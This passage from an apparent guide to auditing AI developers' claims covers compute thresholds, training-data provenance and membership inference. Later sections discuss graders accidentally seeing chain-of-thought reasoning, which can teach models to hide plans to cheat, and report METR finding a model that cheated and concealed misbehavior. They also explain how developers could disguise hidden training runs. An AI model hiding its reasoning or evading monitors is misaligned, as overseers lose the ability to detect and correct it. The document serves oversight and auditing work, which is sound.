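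A specialist can determine the precision from the training code and estimate the utilisation from the log, the type of model and the network between the machines. The auditor must also know which operations to count. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. A counter on the chip would include this repeated work, but the Commission excludes it. A generalist could easily compare a figure that includes the repeated work with one that doesn't, and wrongly report a discrepancy.

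### The $5.6 million

DeepSeek's report also gives a widely quoted cost of $5.576 million. This is 2.788 million hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. DeepSeek describes the machines as its own cluster, so the figure is an estimate of what the same hours would have cost to rent, and there may be no invoice for that amount.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its $5.6 million cost figure covers only the "official training" and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure is calculated only from chip-hours and a price, so it also leaves out salaries and whatever DeepSeek spent on acquiring data. The final run may well have used $5.6 million worth of chip time, and an auditor could confirm that from the schedule and a market price. But the report doesn't claim that DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million to develop. To estimate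 the development cost, an auditor would need the hours that went into the excluded work, which the report doesn't give.

### What the law counts

Legislators have had to decide which computing to count, and their answers differ from DeepSeek's and from each other. Under the EU's AI Act, a model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Commission's guidelines also use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it generates language, or images or video from text. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

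For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes:

- every stage of training that changes the weights, from pre-training to reinforcement learning
- the generation of synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples (if the developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, all 100 count)
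- the earlier training behind any existing weights that the developer started from or merged in.

The developer need not count:

- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- research that helps only through lessons learnt by humans, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learns, or of auxiliary models such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning
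- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the repeated calculations that save memory.

The rule on earlier weights raises the larger Apertus 1.5 model's total from about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to about 7 × 10^24. The first figure covers its 2 trillion new tokens, using the first formula, and the second adds the 15 trillion tokens used to train the weights it started from. Late in DeepSeek-V3's training, DeepSeek used material from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to pass on R1's abilities. The compute used to generate R1's answers would count if they weren't public, though the compute used to train R1 would not. DeepSeek's table of hours has no line for generating the answers, but this is unlikely to matter here because the run's compute would have to triple to reach the threshold.

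All operations count equally, regardless of numerical precision. Developers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be within the permitted margin and still be above the threshold. An auditor should treat any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24 as a close call. The Commission also expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and an auditor should ask for this document first.

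The main American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Both integer and floating-point operations count. Orrick's summary doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer may need to calculate one total for the EU and another for California. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, adds that most duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, though the law applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. For a run still in progress, an auditor would have to check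 how much computing the developer plans to use as well as how much it has already used.

These numbers may change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. A study for the Commission's research centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, had already proposed regular reviews. An auditor's report should therefore state the estimated compute as well as whether it is above the threshold, so that the report stays useful if the threshold changes.

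### Compute accounting

Both formulas apply to a run that the developer has named. To find out whether there was another one, the auditor has to account for the whole fleet. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips with the same peak speed as the H800. At 40% utilisation, they perform in a year

100,000 × (31.5 × 10^6) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP

If the developer can't account for 5% of the year's total, the gap is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is six times the EU threshold but still below California's. The EU threshold is only 0.8% of the total, or about three days' work for the fleet, and DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would be about 0.25%. If the accounts balance to within a few percent, an auditor can therefore rule out a very large hidden run, but not one that just exceeds the EU threshold.

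It is better to account in chip-hours and convert only the remainder into FLOP, because the balance then doesn't depend on assumptions about utilisation. Four kinds of record are useful, but each has gaps.

| Record | What it establishes | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset register | Which chips the developer owns, and since when | Rented chips; chips that belong to a subsidiary or partner; chips that nobody has registered |
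| Cloud invoices and contracts | How much capacity the developer rented | Suppliers the auditor doesn't know about; capacity that another company paid for or gave in exchange for shares |
| Scheduler logs | Which job held which chips, and for how long | Jobs that bypassed the scheduler; jobs with misleading labels; entries that an administrator changed |
| Electricity records | How much power a site drew, and when | What the chips were computing; small runs, which disappear among cooling and normal variation |

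The auditor first checks capacity by comparing the chips listed in the asset register with purchase invoices and the supplier's delivery records, then visiting the data centre to check a sample of serial numbers. It is just as important to pick chips on the floor and look for them in the register, which can reveal chips that the developer left out. For rented machines, the auditor then asks each cloud provider to confirm the hours directly and searches the developer's payments for undisclosed providers.

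In the example, 100,000 chips running all year come to 876 million chip-hours. The auditor uses the scheduler logs to divide these among the reported uses. Suppose named training runs account for 300 million hours, experiments and discarded runs for 180 million, serving customers for 270 million, and repairs and idle time for 82 million. That leaves 44 million hours, or 5%, unexplained. Many explanations would be innocent, such as chips that arrived later than the register shows or broken machines that nobody logged. But the developer has to produce evidence for each one. The auditor should then convert any hours still unexplained into computation, assuming the highest plausible utilisation, to find out how large a hidden run could have been.

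Electricity records are useful mainly for checking claims about idle time. A busy chip draws far more power than an idle one, so if the developer reports that much of a site was idle in March but the utility's meter shows the usual load, the difference needs explaining. The meter can't reliably show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, so it helps little if a developer has disguised one as the other.

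Such disguise is the method's most serious weakness. A developer hiding a run would have little reason to leave it among the unexplained hours when it could label the run as experiments or customer service, which already account for 450 million hours. The auditor can sample jobs in proportion to their chip-hours, as described earlier, and look closely at any "experiment" that held thousands of chips for weeks. For customer service, the auditor can compare the hours with the tokens that the finance department billed, but this requires knowing how many tokens a chip can produce in an hour. A developer could also split a large run into many small jobs, each starting from the previous one's checkpoint. A generalist would probably miss that pattern, though a specialist might recognise it.

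Nobody has yet shown that compute accounting works on a leading developer's whole fleet, although the AAL-3 audits that Brundage and colleagues propose depend on it. Hardware that keeps tamper-evident records of its own use could eventually close some of the gaps.

### What a generalist can do alone

Most of the work of checking capacity needs no knowledge of machine learning. A generalist can count chips, trace purchases, confirm hours with cloud providers, search payments for unknown suppliers, compare idle time with electricity meter readings and add everything up. Financial auditors do much the same with warehouses and bank accounts. A generalist can also check whether a developer's published figures are consistent with each other and whether its legal calculation leaves anything out, such as the training that produced the weights the developer started from.

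The generalist can sometimes avoid estimating utilisation by assuming that every chip ran at its 8-bit peak without a pause, which is impossible in practice. At that rate, it takes about 1.4 million H100-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 14 million to reach 10^26. If the auditor has good evidence that everything the law counts took fewer hours than the figure for a threshold, the auditor can conclude without a specialist that the model is below it. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million hours would easily pass this test for California's threshold of 10^26 but fail it for the EU's 10^25, even though the model's actual compute was only about a third of the EU threshold.

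A model that fails the test needs a closer estimate, for which a specialist has to supply or confirm the number of weights in use, the precision and a realistic utilisation. This may take only a few days if the records are good. Sorting the fleet's jobs takes much longer, because the specialist has to work out what each larger job was for, and whether an "experiment" only taught the staff something or also produced data or weights that ended up in the released model.

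## Checking a claim about training data

An auditor can count chips, but a dataset is easy to copy and there may be no invoice for it. The evidence for a data claim therefore comes mostly from the developer's own files and logs, and what an auditor can conclude from them depends on the claim. For example, a developer that may have trained a model on the archive of a newspaper, the *Gazette*, could make four different claims.

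| Claim | Main evidence | What would refute it | Who can do the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We trained on the archive" | Delivery record, provenance record, log of the files the run opened | No file from the archive in the log | Mostly a generalist |
| "We had a licence for it" | Contract, payments | A contract that doesn't allow training, or that began after the run | A generalist with a lawyer |
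| "We did not train on it" | Search of all the training text, or a large random sample | One article | A specialist for the search |
| "This is the full list of our sources" | Storage log, token counts, interviews | One unlisted dataset | Both, with some doubt remaining |

Exclusion and a full list are completeness claims, so tracing individual articles can't confirm them.

### Following a source into the run

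To confirm that a run used a source, the auditor follows the text from its arrival at the company to the training job:

1. The auditor finds the record of the download or delivery, and the raw copy that the developer kept.
2. The auditor picks some articles from the raw copy and looks for them in the cleaned text, noting what the cleaning script removed.
3. A specialist converts the tokenised files back into text, to find which of them contain the articles.
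4. The auditor checks that the storage system's log shows the run opening those files.

The last step matters because developers can prepare text that the model never reads, as the Apertus team did. It also helps to work backwards from files in the log to their sources, as with chips and the asset register.

Hashes make the tracing more reliable. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes even a single comma in the file, the program produces a different string. If the developer gives an outsider the hash of each dataset before training, an auditor can recalculate the hashes a year later and check whether the files have changed. A hash that the developer first calculates when the auditor arrives is much less useful.

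The *Order on Class Certification* (2025), from a copyright case against the AI developer Anthropic in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, explains the method's limits. The program's output depends on formatting as well as content, so two copies of one novel in different file types won't match unless someone extracts and standardises the text. For a looser comparison, software can split each book into passages, hash them separately and count how many match.

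Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not that a training run used them. Aguirre and Millet built a prototype that uses a security chip to tie the hashes of the data and code to the resulting weights, but it works only for fine-tuning.

### Licences and contracts

Checking a licence is ordinary audit work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a guide from an industry body, includes reviewing dataset licences and contracts with data suppliers. For the *Gazette*, the auditor would check that the contract allows training on articles and not just displaying them, that it covers the dates and models in question, and that the payments match. Comparing hashes of the delivered files with hashes of the files in the developer's storage would show whether the developer used the licensed copy or one from somewhere else.

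Auditors will find it harder to establish whether the licensor owned the rights. A newspaper, for example, may not own its freelancers' articles. In the Anthropic case, the judge needed several pages to work out who held the copying rights to six books by three writers, because the writers had signed separate agreements with publishers, film companies and firms of their own. No auditor could do this for millions of works, so in practice auditors sample the contracts and accept the licensor's word on ownership.

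A claim that training data was licensed is also different from a claim that its use was lawful. The same court held that training on books did not infringe copyright, yet let authors sue as a class over the downloading of pirated copies. An auditor can report whether a licence existed and what it covered, and leave lawyers to judge whether the use was lawful.

### Showing that a source is absent

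To check an exclusion claim, the auditor needs evidence about all the training text. By the sampling rule, an auditor who checks about 300,000 random documents and finds none from the *Gazette* can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 training documents come from it. A person reading one document a minute would need 5,000 hours to check that many.

Even then, a dataset of 5 billion documents could contain 50,000 *Gazette* articles (1 in 100,000), or several years of a small newspaper. The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every *Gazette* article in the sample. If the cleaning script removed the names of papers and reporters, and the auditor recognises only half of the articles, the auditor must sample 600,000 documents for the same assurance.

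If the auditor has a copy of the archive, searching all the training text is better. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for OLMo 2, a family of models whose full training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. The researchers searched 8.3 tebibytes (about 9 trillion bytes) for passages of 40 or more words that also appeared verbatim in documents the model was not supposed to have seen. They found matches in 156 of those documents and had to discard them.

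*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used a finer measure on the same family. It split each candidate text into 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive words or word fragments) and calculated the share that occurred anywhere in the training data. It treated a text as unseen if the share was below 20%, whereas an earlier benchmark had allowed up to 80%. The texts it accepted still had an average overlap of about 5%. No candidate passed among arXiv papers or in a collection of mathematical proofs and code. Some overlap is normal even for text that a developer never used, because people quote each other and reuse standard phrases. A specialist has to build the search index, but a generalist can interpret the results if both sides agree on a threshold beforehand.

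They also have to agree on what "excluded" means. A developer could block the *Gazette*'s website and still collect its articles from other sites that copied them. It could also have a model reword the articles before training, and a search for exact phrases would then find nothing. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text left out of training may still overlap heavily with the training data, and that a paraphrase of a text used in training may no longer match that data.

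Synthetic data can also bring the archive in indirectly if it came from another company's model that was trained on the archive, and the auditor would need that company's records to find out. A run may also start from existing weights that were trained on an excluded source, as when a developer leaves the *Gazette* out of this year's training but builds on last year's model, which included it.

A developer that says "we filtered out the *Gazette*" may still have trained on some of it, because filters can miss text and this one may have run at only one stage. A testable version of the claim might be that no passage of 40 or more words from the archive appears in any text the developer used at any stage, including synthetic text and the data used to produce the starting weights. That test would not catch reworded articles, so the auditor's report would have to say so.

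### Whether the list is complete

For a run that the developer has declared, the auditor can compare the number of tokens in the listed datasets with the number in the training log, as in the screening test. This exposes a large gap but not a small unlisted source. At roughly 100,000 tokens per book, 200,000 books are 20 billion tokens, only 0.13% of a run of 15 trillion. To find them, the auditor has to match every file the run opened with an entry on the list. A generalist can do this if the storage log is intact and someone other than the data team controls it.

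For undeclared runs, the auditor has to rely on compute accounting and on people. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide has auditors compare the developer's inventory of models with its training job logs, which could reveal a fine-tuning run that nobody listed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), also considers interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology. The value of both depends on how many employees know about the missing data and how willing they are to lie.

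### Testing the model instead of the data

If the developer won't open its data, or the auditor suspects that some is missing, the auditor could try testing the finished model instead. Membership inference uses a model's outputs to test whether a particular text was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues developed the method in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) for models that sort records into categories, including one for hospital discharges.

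The simplest version for a language model uses the probability the model gives to each token of the text. Training on a text tends to raise these probabilities, so the tester averages their logarithms and concludes that the model was trained on the text if the average is high enough. But some texts, such as legal boilerplate, are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them. Better tests adjust for this, for instance by comparing the average with that of a "reference" model that wasn't trained on the text.

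Early results were misleadingly good. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) discusses a popular benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as seen texts and articles from after 2023 as unseen ones. A simple program that looked only at which words an article contained, without using the language model, identified 94.7% of the seen articles with 5% false alarms. This beat the best test proposed with the benchmark. The program was telling old articles from new ones, and the published tests may have been doing much the same.

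For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues took checkpoints from the middle of training and compared text the model had already been trained on with text that came later in the same shuffled order. They ran six tests on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The scores were between 0.487 and 0.513, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and none was significantly above 0.5. Wang and colleagues note that a much stronger test has since worked on language models, but it requires training many reference models from scratch.

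Shi and colleagues tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 and got somewhat better results, with a best average of 0.68. Much of this came from curated mathematics problems, which were far easier to detect than other text. When they deliberately mismatched the seen and unseen texts, scores changed by up to 0.42, which is most of the gap between guessing and a perfect score.

### Can such a test prove anything?

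Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these tests have a more basic problem than weak scores. To convince a judge, the tester has to show how often the test would give a positive result for a developer that had not used the text. Measuring this would require retraining the same model without the text, which an outsider can't do for a large commercial model.

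Zhang and colleagues also reject the usual substitutes, newer articles and unpublished drafts. Newer articles differ in date and subject from the one in dispute. Publishing an article leads other people to quote and discuss it, so a model may predict the published version better than a draft even if it was never trained on the article. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found that tests often misidentify close neighbours of training examples as training examples, and that an accused developer could use this to discredit the auditor in court.

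Banaei and colleagues built the comparison that outsiders lack. They repeated a 50-billion-token training stage of the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has 1 billion weights, using the Allen Institute's data in its original order. They had prepared 7,814 pairs of documents of similar source, length and difficulty, and they flipped a coin to choose which document from each pair to add to the training data. The institute's own model was trained on the same text without these additions, so it served as an almost ideal reference.

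Even with this reference, the test caught only 3.8% of the documents the model had read once, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an auditor ran it on 1,000 articles, 100 of which the developer had used, it would correctly flag about 4 and wrongly flag 9. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of text raised the detection rate to 31.4%, although Banaei and colleagues added this analysis after fixing their plan. Repetition increased detection more, and the test caught most papers the model had read four to eight times.

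The experiment also supports Rezaei and Liu's worry. Training on arXiv papers made the model better at predicting similar papers it had not been trained on. This general effect was larger than the additional gain from training on a particular paper.

Testing a whole collection works much better. With 13 pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs when they used a reference model that had read the same data in a different order, and 87 when they used the checkpoint from just before the stage. An auditor inside the company might be able to get that checkpoint, so Zhang and colleagues' objection is weaker for an insider testing a collection than for an author testing one book. But the auditor would still need closely matched documents that the developer certainly didn't use, and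 developers don't choose training data at random outside experiments.

A determined developer could also weaken the test by rewording texts before training on them. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on reworded texts and then tested it with the originals. The tests did much worse than when the model had trained on the originals, though some signal remained.

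Zhang and colleagues recommend planting evidence in advance instead. The *Gazette* could add a random nine-digit number to each article before publication. A tester would later check how predictable the real number is to the model compared with the other possibilities, about a billion in all. If the model never saw the number, the chance that it ranks among the 1,000 most predictable is at most one in a million. This calculation doesn't require retraining anything. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) claims that planted material can work even if the developer paraphrases everything, but it relies on simulations and has no results from real models. Planting also can't help with articles already in circulation.

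Another option is extraction, in which the tester tries to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. A match would be hard to explain if the text had never been in the training data, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the developer excluded it.

### What outsiders found when courts opened the data

Courts can compel access that an auditor can only request. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by a group of authors over the company's use of their books, the plaintiffs obtained internal messages and catalogues, and experts for both sides analysed what Anthropic had downloaded. According to the *Order on Fair Use* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded 196,640 books from a pirate collection called Books3 in early 2021 and at least 5 million copies from another, LibGen, that June. The company took at least 2 million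 more from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. The court found that the co-founder knew Books3 and LibGen were pirated, and that the company knew the Pirate Library Mirror was too.

Both sides identified the named authors' works using hashes and ISBNs, the standard numbers for published books. They could do this because Anthropic had catalogues for its own purposes, such as removing duplicates and stopping its models from reciting books. Developers have practical reasons to know what they hold, so an auditor can reasonably expect such catalogues to exist. But an auditor can't answer every question from them. Neither side had systematically counted how many books appeared in more than one collection, and Anthropic's expert had checked only 82 popular titles.

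The download figures show what Anthropic possessed, but not what it trained each model on. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the company selected books for training from a central library. An auditor checking a claim about one model would need the records of that selection. The company also noticed a "performance hit" after it stopped training on the pirated books, which is evidence that it had used them for some models. Ertan and colleagues point out that the fair-use ruling relied on documents and admissions, not on technical analysis of a model's behavior. A generalist could have read most of that evidence.

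The public record of *New York Times v. OpenAI* is more informative about the limits on inspectors than about what they found. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) covers data that Microsoft, a co-defendant, held from the later training of OpenAI's models. It allows the newspapers' lawyers and experts to:

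- examine the data on a secured laptop in a room that Microsoft chooses, after five days' notice
- request additional search software, which Microsoft must approve
- run automated searches around the clock if they arrange this in advance
- note file names, numbers of matches and other statistics, but not copy the data itself
- request limited printouts, to which Microsoft may object.

The inspectors cannot bring phones or other recording devices into the room, and Microsoft may watch them from outside. These terms would suit many audits, since the inspectors' notes can contain the match counts that an auditor needs. But the order restricts the notes to the plaintiffs' lawyers and other approved people, so the results become public only if they appear in an open court filing. The inspectors also worked for one side of the dispute, so they were the developer's adversaries rather than third-party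 auditors.

OpenAI tried to keep the newspapers' expert, the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, from seeing confidential documents because he worked for another AI company. The judge let him see them because OpenAI hadn't shown that his employer was a meaningful competitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Block AI Researcher From Seeing Files in NYT Row* (2025).

More recent disputes in the case concern what ChatGPT produced. Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised chat logs (eWeek, *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*), and later another 88 million output logs from before the company added a filter against reciting protected texts (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). These logs could contain recited articles, but they don't list the training data. OpenAI has also challenged how the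 *Times* obtained the copied passages in its complaint, asking for the prompts and for permission to question the consultant involved (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*, 2026). An auditor who relies on extraction should therefore record every prompt, including those that failed.

### The EU's public summary

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template has sections for the names of the main public datasets, the web domains the developer crawled, and any use of licensed, user or synthetic data. It also covers how the developer respected opt-outs from text and data mining and removed illegal content.

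The summary is much less detailed than a data manifest. The developer only has to give the amount of text as a broad range, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. It has to list only the top 10% of crawled domains by volume, and smaller companies can list fewer. It can state that it has commercial licences without naming the rightsholders. A correct summary could therefore omit the *Gazette* even if the developer had crawled its whole website.

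The Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for enforcement, can check whether a developer has completed the template and demand corrections. Under the Act, it isn't expected to assess the training data work by work, and no independent auditor has to confirm the summary. An auditor with access to the storage log could test the summary by looking in the log for the datasets it names and by calculating from the log which domains belong in the top 10%. A generalist could do most of this once a specialist had matched the training files to their web addresses.

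## Checking a claim about how the model was trained

An auditor has to infer a training practice from the traces that people or their software left, because a practice has no identifier like a chip's serial number or a dataset's hash. Developers commonly claim that they kept test questions out of training, completed a safety review before starting the next stage, or paused a run. Some also claim that graders did not see the model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning.

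Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In reinforcement learning, another language model often grades each attempt. If the grader can read the reasoning as well as the answer, it may mark the model down for writing that it plans to cheat. The model may then learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Developers and outside evaluators read the reasoning to catch misbehavior, so they don't want training to shape it.

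### Seven kinds of evidence

The table puts the evidence for a practice roughly in order of the technical skill an auditor needs to use it.

| Evidence | What a generalist can establish | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interview | Whether people in different teams describe the same rule, and who was responsible for it | Whether the software did what they believe it did |
| Written policy | That the rule existed on a certain date, and what exceptions it allowed | Whether anybody followed it |
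| Dated approval | That a named person signed before the work began | What that person had looked at |
| Access log | Which accounts and programs opened which files, and when | What a program did with the contents |
| Configuration file | That a setting had the required value when the run started | Whether the code obeys the setting |
| Training code | That the version on file is the one that ran, by comparing hashes | What the code does, which takes a specialist |
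| Behavior of the running system | The result of a test that a specialist designed and the generalist watched | Whether the system behaved the same way during the original run |

Evidence that takes more skill to read isn't always better. An access log that the engineers can edit may be less reliable than an approval stored by the legal department, and an interview can reveal an exception that nobody wrote down.

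How far down the table the auditor has to go depends on the claim. To check that a safety review came before the next stage, the auditor mostly needs to compare dates. If the reviewers signed on 3 March and the cluster schedule shows that the next stage began on 2 March, the claim is false, and a generalist can report that without knowing what the stage did. The auditor should take both dates from systems that the signatories can't edit, and check that the reviewers tested the checkpoint that the next stage started from, not an earlier one. It is harder to tell whether the review was a formality, but one clue is whether any review has ever delayed a stage.

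To verify a claim that test questions stayed out of training, auditors need both dates and a specialist's check that the filter works, as in the screening test described earlier.

### From the policy to the code

Suppose a developer claims that its graders never see the model's reasoning. A testable version would be that no grader whose score affected training received any of the reasoning during the reinforcement learning run used to train the released model.

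The auditor could begin by separately asking the people who write graders and the people who maintain the training software what a grader receives. One engineer might answer "only the final answer" and another "the whole transcript with the reasoning cut out". If the second answer is correct, the claim depends on the software that removes the reasoning. A generalist can notice this and ask who tests that software.

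The auditor next reads the written policy to see what it covers. It may forbid showing reasoning to language-model graders but not to human raters, or it may apply only to graders that judge honesty. The auditor can then compare the graders approved before the run with those named in the configuration file. If a team added a grader in the third week, it won't be on the approved list.

The access log may not help much here, because training software can pass text to a grader without anyone opening a file. But if the grader runs as a separate service, the developer may have logged each request and its text. A generalist could read a sample of those requests and look for reasoning in them.

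The configuration file might contain a setting that hides the reasoning from graders. A generalist can confirm that the setting was on at launch and covers every grader listed, but not that the code applies it correctly. Suppose the software deletes everything between the markers that open and close the reasoning. If the model reaches its length limit while still reasoning, there is no closing marker, and the software may send the grader everything. Or another team may write a grader that reads the raw transcript and skips the deletion step. In both cases the policy, the approval and the setting would all be in order, and the staff would sincerely say that graders see only answers.

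A specialist could find either fault by reading the code. They could also put an unusual phrase in the reasoning of test examples, send the examples through every grader and record what each grader receives. Some of the examples should stop partway through the reasoning. A generalist can watch the test and check that the software's hash matches the one recorded for the original job. But an engineer can change the code the next day, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions no longer apply.

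Questioning the finished model is less helpful. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model cheated and concealed misbehavior, and that it did so fairly openly. METR found this somewhat reassuring, taking it as a sign that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It would be more worried if future models showed far fewer such faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. Clean reasoning could come from a well-behaved model or from one that had learned in training to hide misbehavior. METR considers it impossible to rule out the second case in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

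### When developers broke their own rule by accident

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought, and used it to scan past runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment of OpenAI's account, the scan showed that graders had received the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for several recent models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts.

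Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* draws on the company's own disclosures. In a risk update for its Claude Mythos model, Anthropic reported that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, the part of the training software that turns results into scores. The same technical error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and gone unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed far fewer attempts during Opus 4.6's training, concentrated near the end. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding the earlier error. An auditor who learns of a breach should ask what the company changed afterwards and whether anyone has tested the change.

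These cases matter for audits because staff could have given a false assurance in good faith. Before the scan, an OpenAI engineer who said that graders never saw the reasoning could have been repeating what everyone on the team believed, and more interviews would have produced the same answer.

A sample of what the graders received could have revealed the breach. By the sampling formula used for data files, an auditor needs to check only 36 random attempts for a 95% chance of finding at least one exposed chain of thought if 8% of attempts contain one, and 199 if 1.5% do. A generalist could read that many in a few days if the developer had stored the text. To catch an error like the earlier one in Opus 4.6, the auditor should sample each stage of training separately, because a sample spread over the whole run could easily miss a small cluster near the end.

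Finding the breach is much easier than judging whether it did any harm. OpenAI argued that the harm was unlikely to be substantial, mainly because the graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave, and because OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can read the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

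Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the discovery would otherwise have caused. But the evidence can't rule out a small, damaging effect. OpenAI had compared graders that could see the reasoning with "blind" graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions did. If blind graders disagree 3% of the time, as the reviewer thinks plausible, a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning could go unnoticed.

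In the reviewer's hypothetical example of such an effect, the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those, about 15 in every million attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). Over a large enough run, this might still teach the model to stop mentioning the wish without changing OpenAI's overall measure. The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%. A better estimate would require knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which the company treats as commercially sensitive.

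How convincing this is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer found OpenAI's account very reasonable if unstated facts are assumed to favor the company, somewhat weaker if undefended statements are ignored, and "absolutely not convincing" if the company might have reported selectively. An auditor has to choose among the same assumptions whenever a developer offers a representation, and the assurance level should reflect that choice.

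Even a correct claim about graders may leave a reader too optimistic. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model could inherit reasoning distorted by an earlier mistake. Reinforcement learning on answers alone can also change the reasoning. The reviewer thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

### METR's assurance checklist

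When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities and the results of monitoring the model's reasoning were not misleading. Readers could not judge the exact wording for themselves. Lucas Sato wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted specific language and other details of the checklist, but that the redactions did not affect its conclusions.

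A later METR report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, better shows what such a checklist can cover. METR summarized OpenAI's assurances in a table and said it had "not independently verified these statements" but assumed they were true. The table below lists most of these assurances, with evidence an auditor could use to test each one.

| OpenAI's assurance, in summary | Evidence that could test it | Who could do the work |
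| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities | Training data and code; tests of earlier checkpoints | A specialist |
| No direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Samples of what graders received; training code | A generalist for the samples, a specialist for the code |
| Capabilities are in line with the growth in effective training compute | Compute records; results from earlier models | A specialist |
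| No known evidence directly contradicts METR's main results | Internal test results; interviews | A generalist for the search, a specialist to interpret what turns up |
| OpenAI shared any tools or techniques known to improve performance drastically | Inventory of internal tools; interviews | Both |
| OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | List of internal uses; access logs | Mostly a generalist |
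| The model cannot perform security-critical functions without some human oversight | Permissions; approval records | Mostly a generalist, with a specialist to test the permissions |

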